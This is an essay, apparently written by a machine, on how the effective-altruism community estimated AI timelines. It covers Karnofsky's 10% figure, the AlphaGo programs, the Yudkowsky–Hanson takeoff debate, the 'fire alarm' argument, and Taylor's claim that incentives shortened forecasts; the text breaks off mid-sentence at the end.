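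Some readers complained to Slate Star Codex that a list of possible probabilities of AI risk went no lower than 0.01%. One of them put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. In the illustrative example with a 2% threshold, both probabilities are far too low to justify the programme. The difference between them would matter only if the potential loss were large enough to lower the threshold to 0.01% or below.

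The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* makes a different defence by comparing work on AI safety to voting, which people consider reasonable even though one vote is very unlikely to decide an election. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects all small probabilities. But past elections give some idea of how often one vote matters, while nobody has similar data on how often a safety grant prevents a disaster.

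The objection mostly doesn't apply to Karnofsky's reasoning, because evidence about timelines could have changed his decision, and he based the size of the stakes on the agricultural and industrial revolutions, not on the number of people who might ever live. It applies much more strongly to someone who treats any chance above zero as enough and puts no limit on the loss.

In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews, who now works for the renamed Open Philanthropy, called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong to dismiss AI in 2015. He had assumed that mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be reacting if the danger were real, and he had distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. These were mistakes about how likely powerful AI was, and correcting them doesn't make it sensible to pay the wizard.

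### The guesswork behind a round number

Ten percent is a round figure, and putting it in a formula can make a guess look like a measurement. Karnofsky partly guarded against this by giving two lower limits, 1%, which he was highly confident in, and 10%, which he considered only moderately robust. A funder whose threshold is below 1% can rely on the first limit, while one whose threshold is 5% has to trust the second. If the threshold is 15%, neither limit is enough. The exact value of *p* matters only when it is close to the threshold. Karnofsky also presented the 10% partly as a working assumption, writing that it was appropriate to "act as though" the chance was at least that high.

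Rounding is a smaller problem than the way people arrive at their guesses. Adamczewski gives the unprocessed answers from the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. They imply very different chances that machines will be able to do all human work within 20 years:

| Question | Median chance within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Every task, respondents named years | 50% |
| Every task, respondents named probabilities | 30% |
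| Every occupation, respondents named years | under 10% |
| Every occupation, respondents named probabilities | 2% |

Wording affects the answers even when the question asks for a probability instead of a median date. A funder with a 10% threshold would act on the answers about tasks but not on those about occupations.

The other quantities in the rule are even less certain than *p*. Two careful people might disagree about *p* by a factor of ten and about *r* by a factor of a thousand. They can use the rule to find out which disagreement matters, but not to settle it. In 2016 the community could estimate *p* from surveys, hardware trends and long discussions, but it had hardly anything comparable for *r*.

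### Five-year and fifty-year plans

Even an accurate 10% leaves out most of what some planners need. These three invented forecasts all give a 10% chance of arrival within 20 years:

| Forecast | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same chance every year | 2.6% | 10% | 23% | 132 years |
| Soon, or not for centuries | 8% | 10% | 12% | centuries |
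| Slow start, then rapid progress | about 0% | 10% | 80% | about 35 years |

Someone planning an emergency programme for the next five years should care most about the second forecast, and someone setting up a research institute to last fifty years about the third. Neither can tell from a single 20-year probability which forecast they are dealing with.

Adamczewski recommended summarizing the AI Impacts survey with at least two points from the distribution, not just the year with a 50% chance. For a very short summary, he combined the answers about tasks and occupations and suggested giving a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These dates show that the respondents were very uncertain, which the median of 2073 would hide. In a longer summary, he would also report how much they disagreed. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

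Two points are still not enough for every decision. Someone with a ten-year plan in 2024 would need the chance of arrival by 2034, and the 20% figure for 2048 shows only that this chance is lower than 20%. The safest approach is to use the chance of arrival within the period the plan covers.

The probability needs a further correction for work that takes a long time, because such work is useless if AI arrives before it is finished. If the work takes *n* years and the planning period is *H* years, the relevant probability is P(*n* < *T* ≤ *H*), where *T* is the number of years until AI arrives. If AI has the same chance of arriving each year and a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, there is only a 2.4% chance that it arrives within that period but after 15-year work is finished. That is barely above the 2% threshold in the illustrative example, although the work may also help if AI arrives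 later.

Allowing for AI timelines often reduces the value of a long project less than people fear. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, which is roughly how long a book needs to have much effect. Another book would therefore keep about 80% of its expected value, though he once thought there was no time to write one. In Forethought's article, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

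### Whether better estimates change decisions

Once *p* is clearly above the threshold, a more precise estimate can't change a decision about whether to act. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022). He agreed that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred, but he thought that for a more reasonable range of dates, most of the necessary work was the same, such as better risk assessment, basic safety research and serious regulation. Surveys had already shown that many experts considered AGI this century plausible, so further work on timelines would add less. Brundage later changed his mind because he came to think that most policymakers act only when they see a situation as urgent.

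Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of the most advanced AI. In *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025), she argued that a plan that has to change with every new forecast is probably too fragile. She thought people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close. She had seen people abandon projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster but worse ones, as if their work had to be finished by the median date to count at all. Medians were still guiding decisions, often badly, nine years after Karnofsky published his 10% estimate.

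The commenter tlevin agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but listed several decisions that better timeline estimates would improve. Someone deciding whether to go to graduate school has to weigh the expertise gained against the years lost. A philanthropist has to decide how much to spend now and how much to save. Anyone trying to influence the US government needs to know whether the current administration will make the most important decisions about AI. In the same discussion, David Manheim thought the difference between five and seven years did not change which policies were needed, though it mattered politically.

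These positions are closer than they seem. Elmore said that planning a career was one of the better reasons to think about timelines, and she was mainly criticizing people who use them to choose between policies. The difference between five years and thirty matters a great deal to someone about to start a six-year degree, though refining an estimate from ten years to nine is seldom important.

The date that matters for such plans may also come before transformative AI arrives. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, June 2026) proposed defining timelines by what people can still do to shape the outcome, rather than by what AI can do. If a few companies and governments settle the important questions three years before transformative AI arrives, research finished two years before it arrives is too late.

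Better estimates also matter for large budgets. In the comments on Brundage's article, one reader pointed out that doubling the estimated chance of powerful AI within ten years can justify spending twice as much on something useful only if it arrives in that time. For projects that could use up almost all of effective altruism's money, such as funding a leading AI laboratory, a change in the estimate could decide whether to go ahead. Brundage replied that he would probably mention such projects as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the article.

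## AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the search for a decisive sign

In 2016 and 2017 the community's most discussed new evidence on timelines came from board games. In March 2016, two months before Karnofsky published his 10% estimate, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world (Science News, *Year in review*, 2016). DeepMind announced two stronger successors in late 2017. Some people took these programs as a sign that human-level AI was closer than they had thought, while others saw only better game-playing software.

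### How the programs learned

A Go player often has more than two hundred legal moves, and the opponent has nearly as many replies to each, so no program can check every line of play. The best programs before AlphaGo used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays out many partly random games from the current position and spends more time on the moves that win most often. AlphaGo added two neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. The first network initially learned to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo then improved by *self-play*, playing against versions of itself and learning from the results.

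AlphaGo Zero used no human games. DeepMind combined AlphaGo's two networks into one. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), this made self-play much simpler and let the program start from random moves. During each game, the search found slightly better moves than the network alone would have chosen. The network learned to imitate those moves, which improved the next search. AlphaZero applied the same method to three games, training a separate network for each.

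| Program | Learned from | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Expert games, then self-play | Beat European champion Fan Hui 5–0 (October 2015) and Lee Sedol 4–1 (March 2016) |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Self-play only | Passed the best humans at Go within three days |
| AlphaZero (December 2017) | Self-play only | Beat the leading programs at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go |

AlphaGo Zero needed little time but a great deal of practice. It played five million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A professional who played three games a day would need more than 4,500 years to play as many.

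### Whether AlphaGo was ahead of schedule

DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui in January 2016, and many people thought it had come a decade early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, and Bostrom had both expected such a win to take about another decade. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that people occasionally asked him for signs that little time might remain, and that this was one, unlike the chess computer Deep Blue or self-driving cars.

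Just before the match with Lee, Brundage (2016) argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo's previous victory was impressive but less sudden than it looked, because earlier programs had run on far less hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage found no rival with more than about 36 ordinary processors, though one from Facebook used 64 graphics processors. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores.

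DeepMind had also tested AlphaGo on smaller machines. With 48 processors and one graphics processor, it was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, and perhaps no stronger than the newest. Extra hardware alone raised its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, from about 2,200 to over 3,000, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional. A player rated 800 points above an opponent should win about 99 games in 100.

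DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's Go program. Even so, Facebook's program had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months by using neural networks. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo's victory came from both better methods and unusual amounts of hardware, data and effort, and that nobody could yet say how much each had contributed.

Some experts had not expected a long wait. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go ratings and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years, one year too early. In 2015 Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage it would take five years at most. Brundage made his own projection by extending the relation between hardware and Elo rating to the longer thinking time in the coming match. This put AlphaGo close to Lee's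 rating of about 3,500, even if the program did not improve.

Yamashita's success is weaker evidence for trend extrapolation than it seems. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage admitted that an updated forecast would probably have given a later date. It is also easy to pick the best extrapolation once the result is known.

That May, Karnofsky took much the same view as Brundage. He called it "debatable" whether AlphaGo should have surprised anyone, given the investment and hardware behind it.

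### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about how advanced AI would develop. Yudkowsky thought a single project with the right insight might rapidly overtake the rest of the world, which they called a "local foom". Hanson expected AI to improve through many specialised parts, built by firms that trade with one another. Their argument was about takeoff, but it also matters for estimating when advanced AI will arrive. If a few simple methods are enough, researchers might find them soon, whereas developing thousands of separate parts would probably take much longer.

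During the Lee match, Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that the result supported his side. He noted that AlphaGo had gone from beating a European champion to beating Lee in five months. Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from one inhabitant to overcrowded in the same five months. He also argued that DeepMind had borrowed very little from the companies that sold Go programs, keeping the tree search that everyone knew about and building most of the rest from scratch.

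Yudkowsky also thought that AI spends very little time near human level. He wrote that programs had been about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January". After AlphaGo made some strange moves and lost the fourth game, he added a note saying that it was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that people might be able to exploit a program's flaws for longer than he had thought.

His claim is true only of the top of the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, and Go programs took more than 25. People watching for warning signs therefore had decades in which programs could beat some players but not others, but only months if they waited until programs could challenge professionals.

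Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* that a small, secretive team can often greatly improve one product. A Go program, like most software products, has a narrow range of abilities, so AlphaGo was not clearly unusual. Human-level AI, he argued, would need the range of abilities found in a whole national economy, and nations grow much more steadily than firms because no single innovation matters very much to them. He asked Yudkowsky's side to collect data on many software projects and show that some types of AI advance in larger and more general jumps. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016) records a meeting on 20 April, between the match and Karnofsky's post, at which Karnofsky heard Hanson's doubts about a fast takeoff.

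The argument resumed after AlphaGo Zero. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than *architecture*, the basic design of a system. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, pointed out that AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge people had gained about Go over centuries, and played better as a result. He called this "an element of evidence" for his position. He also admitted he had lost money betting against such rapid progress, because reality had turned out more extreme than his view.

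Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Programmers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and he saw no sign that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool anyone would need. He still thought progress was slow when averaged over all fields.

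This is a good reason not to think AlphaGo Zero was close to AGI, but Yudkowsky had already said that it wasn't. Readers of Hanson's reply objected that earlier game programs had needed a lot of knowledge about each game, and that AlphaGo Zero had replaced most of it with one learning method. But Go suits self-play unusually well. Its rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and AlphaGo Zero could play about 19 games a second in training, far faster than anyone could practise a task like running a hospital.

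Before the Lee match, Brundage had distinguished a general method for building narrow systems, which DeepMind had, from a method for building general systems. AlphaZero fits that description, since the network that played chess could not play Go. AI Impacts heard claims that AlphaZero was a discontinuity, at least in playing several games with one system, but did not investigate them. Its staff thought one such case among many areas of AI would be little reason to expect jumps elsewhere. They wondered whether anyone had previously tried to improve on that measure, and said they would take the case more seriously if researchers had.

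According to AI Impacts, Hanson said that evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains could change his mind. He also wanted someone to track how many US jobs machines were taking over. A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, judges Hanson's predictions slightly better overall but favors Yudkowsky's view of Cyc, a long-running project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson had thought Cyc promising, but modern AI systems don't use it.

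### How much one result should change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how far a result like AlphaGo should move someone's estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and thinks AlphaGo's victory was twice as likely if AI is that near as it was if AI is further off. The rule is

new odds = old odds × P(victory | near) ÷ P(victory | far)

The old odds are 1 to 9, so the new odds are 2 to 9. That is a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

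The same forecaster would get very different results with other factors:

| How much likelier the victory was if AI is near | New probability |
|---|---|
| No likelier | 10% |
| 1.2 times | 12% |
| 2 times | 18% |
| 5 times | 36% |
| 10 times | 53% |

The dispute was over this factor. Hanson's argument implies that it is close to 1, because programmers regularly invent new tools whether or not human-level AI is near. Yudkowsky gave no number, but he called AlphaGo a sign of short timelines, so he probably thought the factor was higher than 1.2. Brundage's and Karnofsky's points about hardware and staff are reasons to lower it. If enough of both would have beaten Lee whether or not human-level AI was near, the victory is weak evidence about whether it was. A funder with a threshold of 15% would start work after an update to 18%, but not after an update to 12%.

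People can be tempted to choose which sign mattered after seeing the result. Yudkowsky said he had named unusually fast progress at Go by a neural network as a warning sign beforehand, but only in private conversation, so others could not check. When he later wrote that people had once treated Go as a sign of AGI, one reader asked who had said so, and another replied that Go had been on their own list.

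Another danger is counting the same news several times. If AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero each justified doubling the odds, together they would justify multiplying them by eight, which would raise a probability of 10% to 47%. But all three came from one company and used closely related methods. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had said before the Lee match that his team meant to try training AlphaGo by self-play alone. Anyone who expected that to work should have changed their estimate very little when it did. If the first program justified doubling the odds and each of the others justified multiplying them by 1.2, the probability would rise from 10% to only 24%.

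### Why Yudkowsky expected no fire alarm

In October 2017, Yudkowsky concluded in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no single result will convince everyone that AI is near if people can always argue about the factor. He was answering people who wanted to put off safety work until AGI was visibly closer.

His title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody did anything, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought this happened because nobody wants to look frightened, so people stay calm and look at the others, who are also staying calm.

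He thought a fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge that it is acceptable to leave, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of fire. He wrote that AI might produce signs like the smoke, but that people would always be able to argue about what they meant.

His example was AlphaGo, which he thought showed that existing methods were more general than he had expected, whereas Deep Blue had mostly shown that chess was easier than people had thought. But others could say that Go was also easier than people had thought, and he had only one history from which to judge how soon AGI follows a Go champion. He also noted that the impressive feats machines achieve first will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, which is a reason to use a smaller factor for any milestone that is reached early.

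Yudkowsky used the history of technology to argue that even experts may get no clear warning of a breakthrough. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but three years later he supervised one. Yudkowsky reasoned that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether success is fifty years away or two.

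He chose cases in which the experts were too pessimistic. Simon and Minsky were too optimistic about AI, and a fair sample would include many inventions that came late or never came. But some cases like Fermi's are enough for his argument, because they show that an expert's confidence does not guarantee a long wait. Fermi's 90% confidence still left a 10% chance, the same probability Karnofsky acted on.

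Yudkowsky also thought AI researchers were judging future progress by their current tools. He asked how long it takes for something at the limit of the whole field's ability to become a week's work for one graduate student, and the most common answer was five years. Yet leading researchers wrote that AGI was far off because they did not know how to build it, their work was hard, and their systems still seemed stupid. He argued that all three could remain true until just before someone succeeded.

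### The question to the panel

Yudkowsky tested such confidence at a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. Yudkowsky did not name the conference but mentioned that Hassabis was there. It was most likely Asilomar in January 2017, where Conn's programme lists Hassabis on the panel about human-level AI.

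One panellist said a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other chose Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The table would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the table. If "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" means the door. Random guessing gets 50% right, and the best programs were scoring between 50% and 60%. This panellist was confident that none would reach 80% or 90%.

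Both predictions were right. A few months later a program reached about 70% on the Winograd schemas, and the best score was still close to that in February 2019, just after the two years ended. Programs passed 90% later that year, after researchers adapted large language models to the task. There is no such clear date for emptying a dishwasher. Robot makers have since filmed machines doing it, but succeeding once on film is much easier than doing it reliably in any kitchen.

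Yudkowsky cared more about the silence than the answers. He argued that anyone who knows what AI will be unable to do in ten years should find it easy to say what it will be unable to do in two. This doesn't quite follow. If AGI needs ten skills, each with an independent 20% chance of arriving within two years, a forecaster can't be very confident that any particular one will fail to arrive. But the chance of getting all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The panellists could therefore have been unsure about each feat and still had good reason to think AGI was far away.

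If one method would supply all ten skills, however, the chance is 20%. The panellists' confidence made sense only if they had reason to think the skills were separate, which Hanson believed and Karnofsky's advisers doubted. The panellists may also have kept quiet simply because few people enjoy making a public prediction that may embarrass them. Yudkowsky joked that DeepMind might try to do whatever they named.

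### Objections from readers and from Grace

One researcher, who expected AI later than Yudkowsky did, replied that Yudkowsky was treating weak evidence as no evidence. An outsider can't rule out a secret breakthrough, but seeing no sign of one should still lower the probability a little. Others thought people could create their own alarm. One pointed out that people leave a building when the fire alarm rings partly because they have practised since childhood, and suggested choosing an AI advance beforehand and training people to respond to it. Another proposed asking machine learning researchers what would alarm them, and going back to them if it happened.

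The most detailed reply came from Grace (2021), who looked at how people respond to real fire alarms and found that many ignore them. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. Grace also collected a month of tweets about ignored alarms, which is weaker evidence because few people tweet that they heard an alarm and went outside.

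She thought alarms mostly help in other ways. They wake people up, they make a building too noisy to stay in, and in schools and dormitories they mean that someone in authority wants everyone out. They also give a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgment. None of this requires a moment when everyone agrees there is danger.

Grace accepted that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious than they should be, but she thought it slowed their response without preventing it. Concern about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering began with a few scientists and spread as others looked into it, and she knew of no single event that had made either worry respectable. She expected concern about AI to build up in the same way. If so, someone who isn't yet convinced should keep watching the evidence and correct for the social pressure to seem relaxed, but need not act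 at once just because no alarm will come.

Yudkowsky and Grace agreed that no technical result was likely to settle the matter. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on the debate, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has since managed them all without any general agreement that AGI was near. The explainer's own example of a possible alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in 2025.

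Grace thought the news that Stephen Hawking feared AI was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for the judgment and others could repeat it without looking foolish.

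## Whether incentives and selection made estimates too short

Yudkowsky thought that fear of looking foolish kept people from admitting that AI might be near. In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in "The AI Timelines Scam" that money, rivalry and the field's treatment of its critics were pushing people the other way, towards early dates. She did not try to refute the technical arguments for early dates, and wrote that she had little to add to what Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, had already said.

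### Taylor's case

Taylor began with an unnamed AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. It also claimed that it had to keep many of its reasons secret because they would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it. One reader guessed she meant MIRI.

Taylor argued that AI projects matter more if AI is possible soon, so people who want funding gain from saying that it is. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his team would simulate a human brain by 2019. His Human Brain Project then won European Union funding, which Taylor put at €1.3 billion, but the deadline passed without a simulated brain. She wrote that people widely considered the project a failure by 2013, but the EU only began funding it that year.

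Fear of a rival can also bring in money. In 1982 Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project to build artificial intelligence by running logic programs on many processors at once. In response, American companies formed a research consortium and the US Defense Department began a large programme. The Japanese project missed most of its goals. In 1992 some American computer scientists told the *New York Times* privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get more government support. Taylor had heard similar arguments about AI risk, that "we" had to build AGI before DeepMind or China did and discuss strategy in private.

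She also thought that AI researchers punished people who doubted them. Dreyfus said that after he published his critique in 1965, colleagues at MIT who worked in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written an early chatbot, made a point of eating with him in public.

Her recent example was Marcus, who in 2018 tweeted an article in which Yoshua Bengio seemed to agree with criticisms Marcus had made of deep learning in 2012. Yann LeCun replied that he and Bengio had long been saying the same, but were trying to do something about it. A DeepMind scientist told Marcus to submit conference papers instead of writing for the *New Yorker*. Taylor argued that if critics must offer their own solution, each ends up supplying another story about how AI might arrive soon.

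Her conclusion was more limited than her title suggested. She was not certain that AGI was more than 20 years away, and she accepted that some researchers might have private evidence that it was near, though she thought this unlikely. She did not think most of the people involved were consciously lying, and instead blamed motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them without noticing. But she wrote that the public was "being duped into believing a lie", and cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

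### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

The previous November, Nate Soares (2018) had announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy covered its research overall.

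MIRI's researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions, such as what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal. Soares thought the results might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. Results like that would be safe to publish. But they might instead resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat but helped researchers discover the methods that do. Nobody could tell in advance which kind an insight would be. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they knew that nothing they said would be repeated outside the room.

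The policy had less to do with short timelines than Taylor's opening story suggests. Soares wrote that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's ideas were unlikely to have time to affect how anyone built it. Keeping them private therefore mattered more if AGI was far away. He also reported "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines inside MIRI", which an organisation would not say if it were using secret evidence to promote one early date.

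Still, in the same post Soares asked engineers to join MIRI, told them that haste was essential, and described many of the staff as "somewhat alarmed" by recent progress in machine learning. He admitted that the policy would make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved their support, and said MIRI could adopt it partly because it was less short of money than before. An organisation trying to raise as much money as possible would probably not have chosen this policy, but donors now had to take more on trust.

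An interview that AI Impacts held with Hanson two months after Taylor's essay provides better evidence for her complaint. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, said she had seen few concrete models of timelines, partly because some people in the community thought such models should not be published, especially if they pointed to a very early date. Taylor said that a well-regarded person in AI risk had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, because getting people to think them through might speed up AI.

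This kind of secrecy can be sensible. A MIRI employee, commenting on Taylor's essay in a personal capacity, compared it to physicists keeping quiet about whether nuclear weapons were possible. If someone expects AGI soon because two technologies would work well together, explaining why could lead somebody to combine them. But outsiders can easily read too much into a secret. The same commenter described how Soviet officials saw that the US Space Shuttle would never save money as its supporters promised, wrongly concluded that it must have a hidden purpose, and built a copy.

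Another commenter suggested a compromise in which forecasters could publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning was private, without revealing it. They could also show the private reasoning to someone whom both they and their critics trusted. Either step would have helped with Open Philanthropy's 10% estimate, which relied on private conversations.

### Alexander's reply

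Scott Alexander thought Taylor had listed some biases towards early dates and then declared early dates a scam, without asking whether other biases favoured late dates. He compared this to calling the Democratic Party a scam because many of its supporters had Democratic families or had seen its advertisements, even though the same kinds of influence affect Republicans. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely whether or not a claim is true gives no reason to believe the claim. Alexander suspected that Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates.

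Other commenters supplied material for that essay. One said that most AI researchers expected AGI late and associated early dates with hype. Researchers who remembered the AI winters worried that more hype would make the field lose credibility and funding. Another commenter pointed out that researchers who say AGI is very far off but narrow AI will have profound uses can attract money without having to think about the dangers.

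Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic. But most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at nonprofits, and few had got their views from executives. One reader replied that nonprofits and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because they sell advice about it. Both could be right, since working at a nonprofit removes the incentive to sell AI products but not the incentive to raise money for AI safety.

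He objected most to the words "scam" and "lie". He expected Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was probably biased like everyone else. He later expanded this objection into a Slate Star Codex post called "Against Lie Inflation". In the discussion that followed, one participant compared early AI dates to telling a friend you will arrive in ten minutes and taking twenty. You may have been careless, or wanted it to be true, but most people would not call it a lie.

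Taylor answered that she did not know how aware the fraudster Bernie Madoff was that he was lying, but she knew that he ran a pyramid scheme. She had a fair point that a scheme can harm people by taking their money, whatever its organisers believe. But investigators could show that Madoff's investments did not exist, while nobody in 2019 could show that AGI was not 20 years away.

She also denied that she could honestly have written an equally good essay about bias towards late dates. She compared her essay to a case in court, where each side presents its evidence and some cases turn out stronger than others. She accepted that the wish to agree with mainstream opinion might push some dates later, but said this did not cancel the pressures she had described. That is true, but anyone correcting a forecast needs to know which pressures are stronger.

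Taylor's example of Marcus was also weaker than it looked. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist whose reply to Marcus she had quoted, wrote that she had left out some context and that he was more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. LeCun had said publicly that researchers were "very far from building truly intelligent machines". Taylor apologised to Lipton and added a note to the essay. She said she had never claimed that Marcus's critics believed in short timelines, only that the way they argued helped such beliefs persist.

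### How to tell inflation from honest belief

If people give early dates because they profit from them, their dates should be earlier than those of similar people who don't profit. They should also give later dates in private than in public, and be reluctant to bet on their public dates. As another test, Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

There is little evidence that the community shortened its timelines for money. Bostrom and Muehlhauser had as much to gain from public alarm as anyone, yet both expected human-level AI later than the experts they cited. Open Philanthropy gives grants instead of seeking them, so an early date would not have brought it more money, although some people it consulted worked in the field it was about to fund. Yudkowsky had bet money against progress as fast as AlphaGo Zero's.

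Mainstream researchers did not seem to be shortening their estimates either. Most of the AAAI Fellows in Etzioni's survey put superintelligence more than 25 years away, and LeCun and other prominent researchers said publicly that AGI was far off. If the need for funding had strongly affected what researchers said about AGI, they would probably have predicted it sooner in public than in an anonymous survey.

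Some results do fit Taylor's theory. AGI researchers and people who volunteered predictions gave earlier dates than others did. But this could also come from selection, which needs no dishonesty. Suppose that 10% of the people who think about the question expect AGI within 20 years, and that they are ten times as likely as the others to make AI risk their career. They will then make up

(0.1 × 10) ÷ (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 53%

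of the people working on it. A newcomer who asks around will find that most of the specialists expect AGI within 20 years, even though everyone answers honestly and nobody has changed their mind.

Selection therefore explains the community's short timelines better than inflation does. Correcting for selection means asking people who considered the subject and then decided to work on something else, rather than looking for financial motives, as one would for inflation.

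### Baumann's case against 10% in ten years

Tobias Baumann, an effective altruist who writes about preventing suffering in the far future, made this point about selection in *Thoughts on short timelines* (late 2018). He argued that the community's "experts" were partly people who had spent years on AI because they already thought it was near, and that few outsiders had confirmed their expertise. Unlike Taylor, he based most of his case on AI itself. He rejected the claim that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and put the chance at no more than 1–2%.

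His main argument was about the pace of progress. If AGI were that close, he would expect to see ground-breaking results all the time, such as a program that learns one game and can then play many others well. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol more than two years earlier, and he had seen nothing comparable since.

How far this should lower the estimate depends on how often such results would appear if AGI were near, and nobody had data on that. Suppose they come about once a year if AGI is less than ten years away, and once every five years otherwise. The chance of seeing none for two and a half years is 8% if AGI is near and 61% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, this lowers an initial estimate of 10% to about 1.5%, close to Baumann's own figure. But if they come only once every two years when AGI is near, the estimate falls only to 5%.

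Baumann accepted that progress might suddenly speed up, but saw little reason to expect it. In his view, AI could do little to speed up its own development until it was already very capable. He also thought extra money would have a limited effect, because AI was already attracting great excitement and talented researchers were probably in short supply. Like AI Impacts, he thought most technologies improve fairly smoothly once people invest heavily in them.

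He also objected to people who gave AGI a 10% chance within ten years simply because the future is so uncertain. By the same reasoning, they would have to give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe and a collapse of the financial system. With 22 such events, all independent, the chance of at least one within ten years would be 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%, but such events have been rarer than that in the past. Finally, he argued that financial markets, where investors lose money if they are wrong, showed no sign of expecting AGI soon.

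This is a strong argument against choosing 10% out of ignorance, but Karnofsky and some commenters on Baumann's post had not done that. One commenter said that some important measures of AI had been growing about tenfold a year since 2012, and cited an OpenAI analysis of the computing power used in AI.

### Hanson's complaint about attention

Hanson, who still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, told AI Impacts in September 2019 that he didn't object to some people studying its risks. A hundred researchers seemed enough to him, and perhaps even ten. But it bothered him that AI took up so much of the attention of people who think seriously about the future. He wanted to see a book on the future with twenty chapters, only one of them about AI.

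In *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (Bergal, 2019), Hanson thought that his long timelines explained much of his disagreement with the community. But he recognised that a long average wait was not enough to justify his position. If AI depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, and the average wait is 200 years, AI has a 0.5% chance of arriving next year, which he called "pretty high".

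He was less worried because he did not think progress was so "lumpy" (made up mostly of a few large advances). In the invented cases below, the average wait is always 200 years, researchers must make the discoveries one after another, and each discovery could come at any time once work on it begins.

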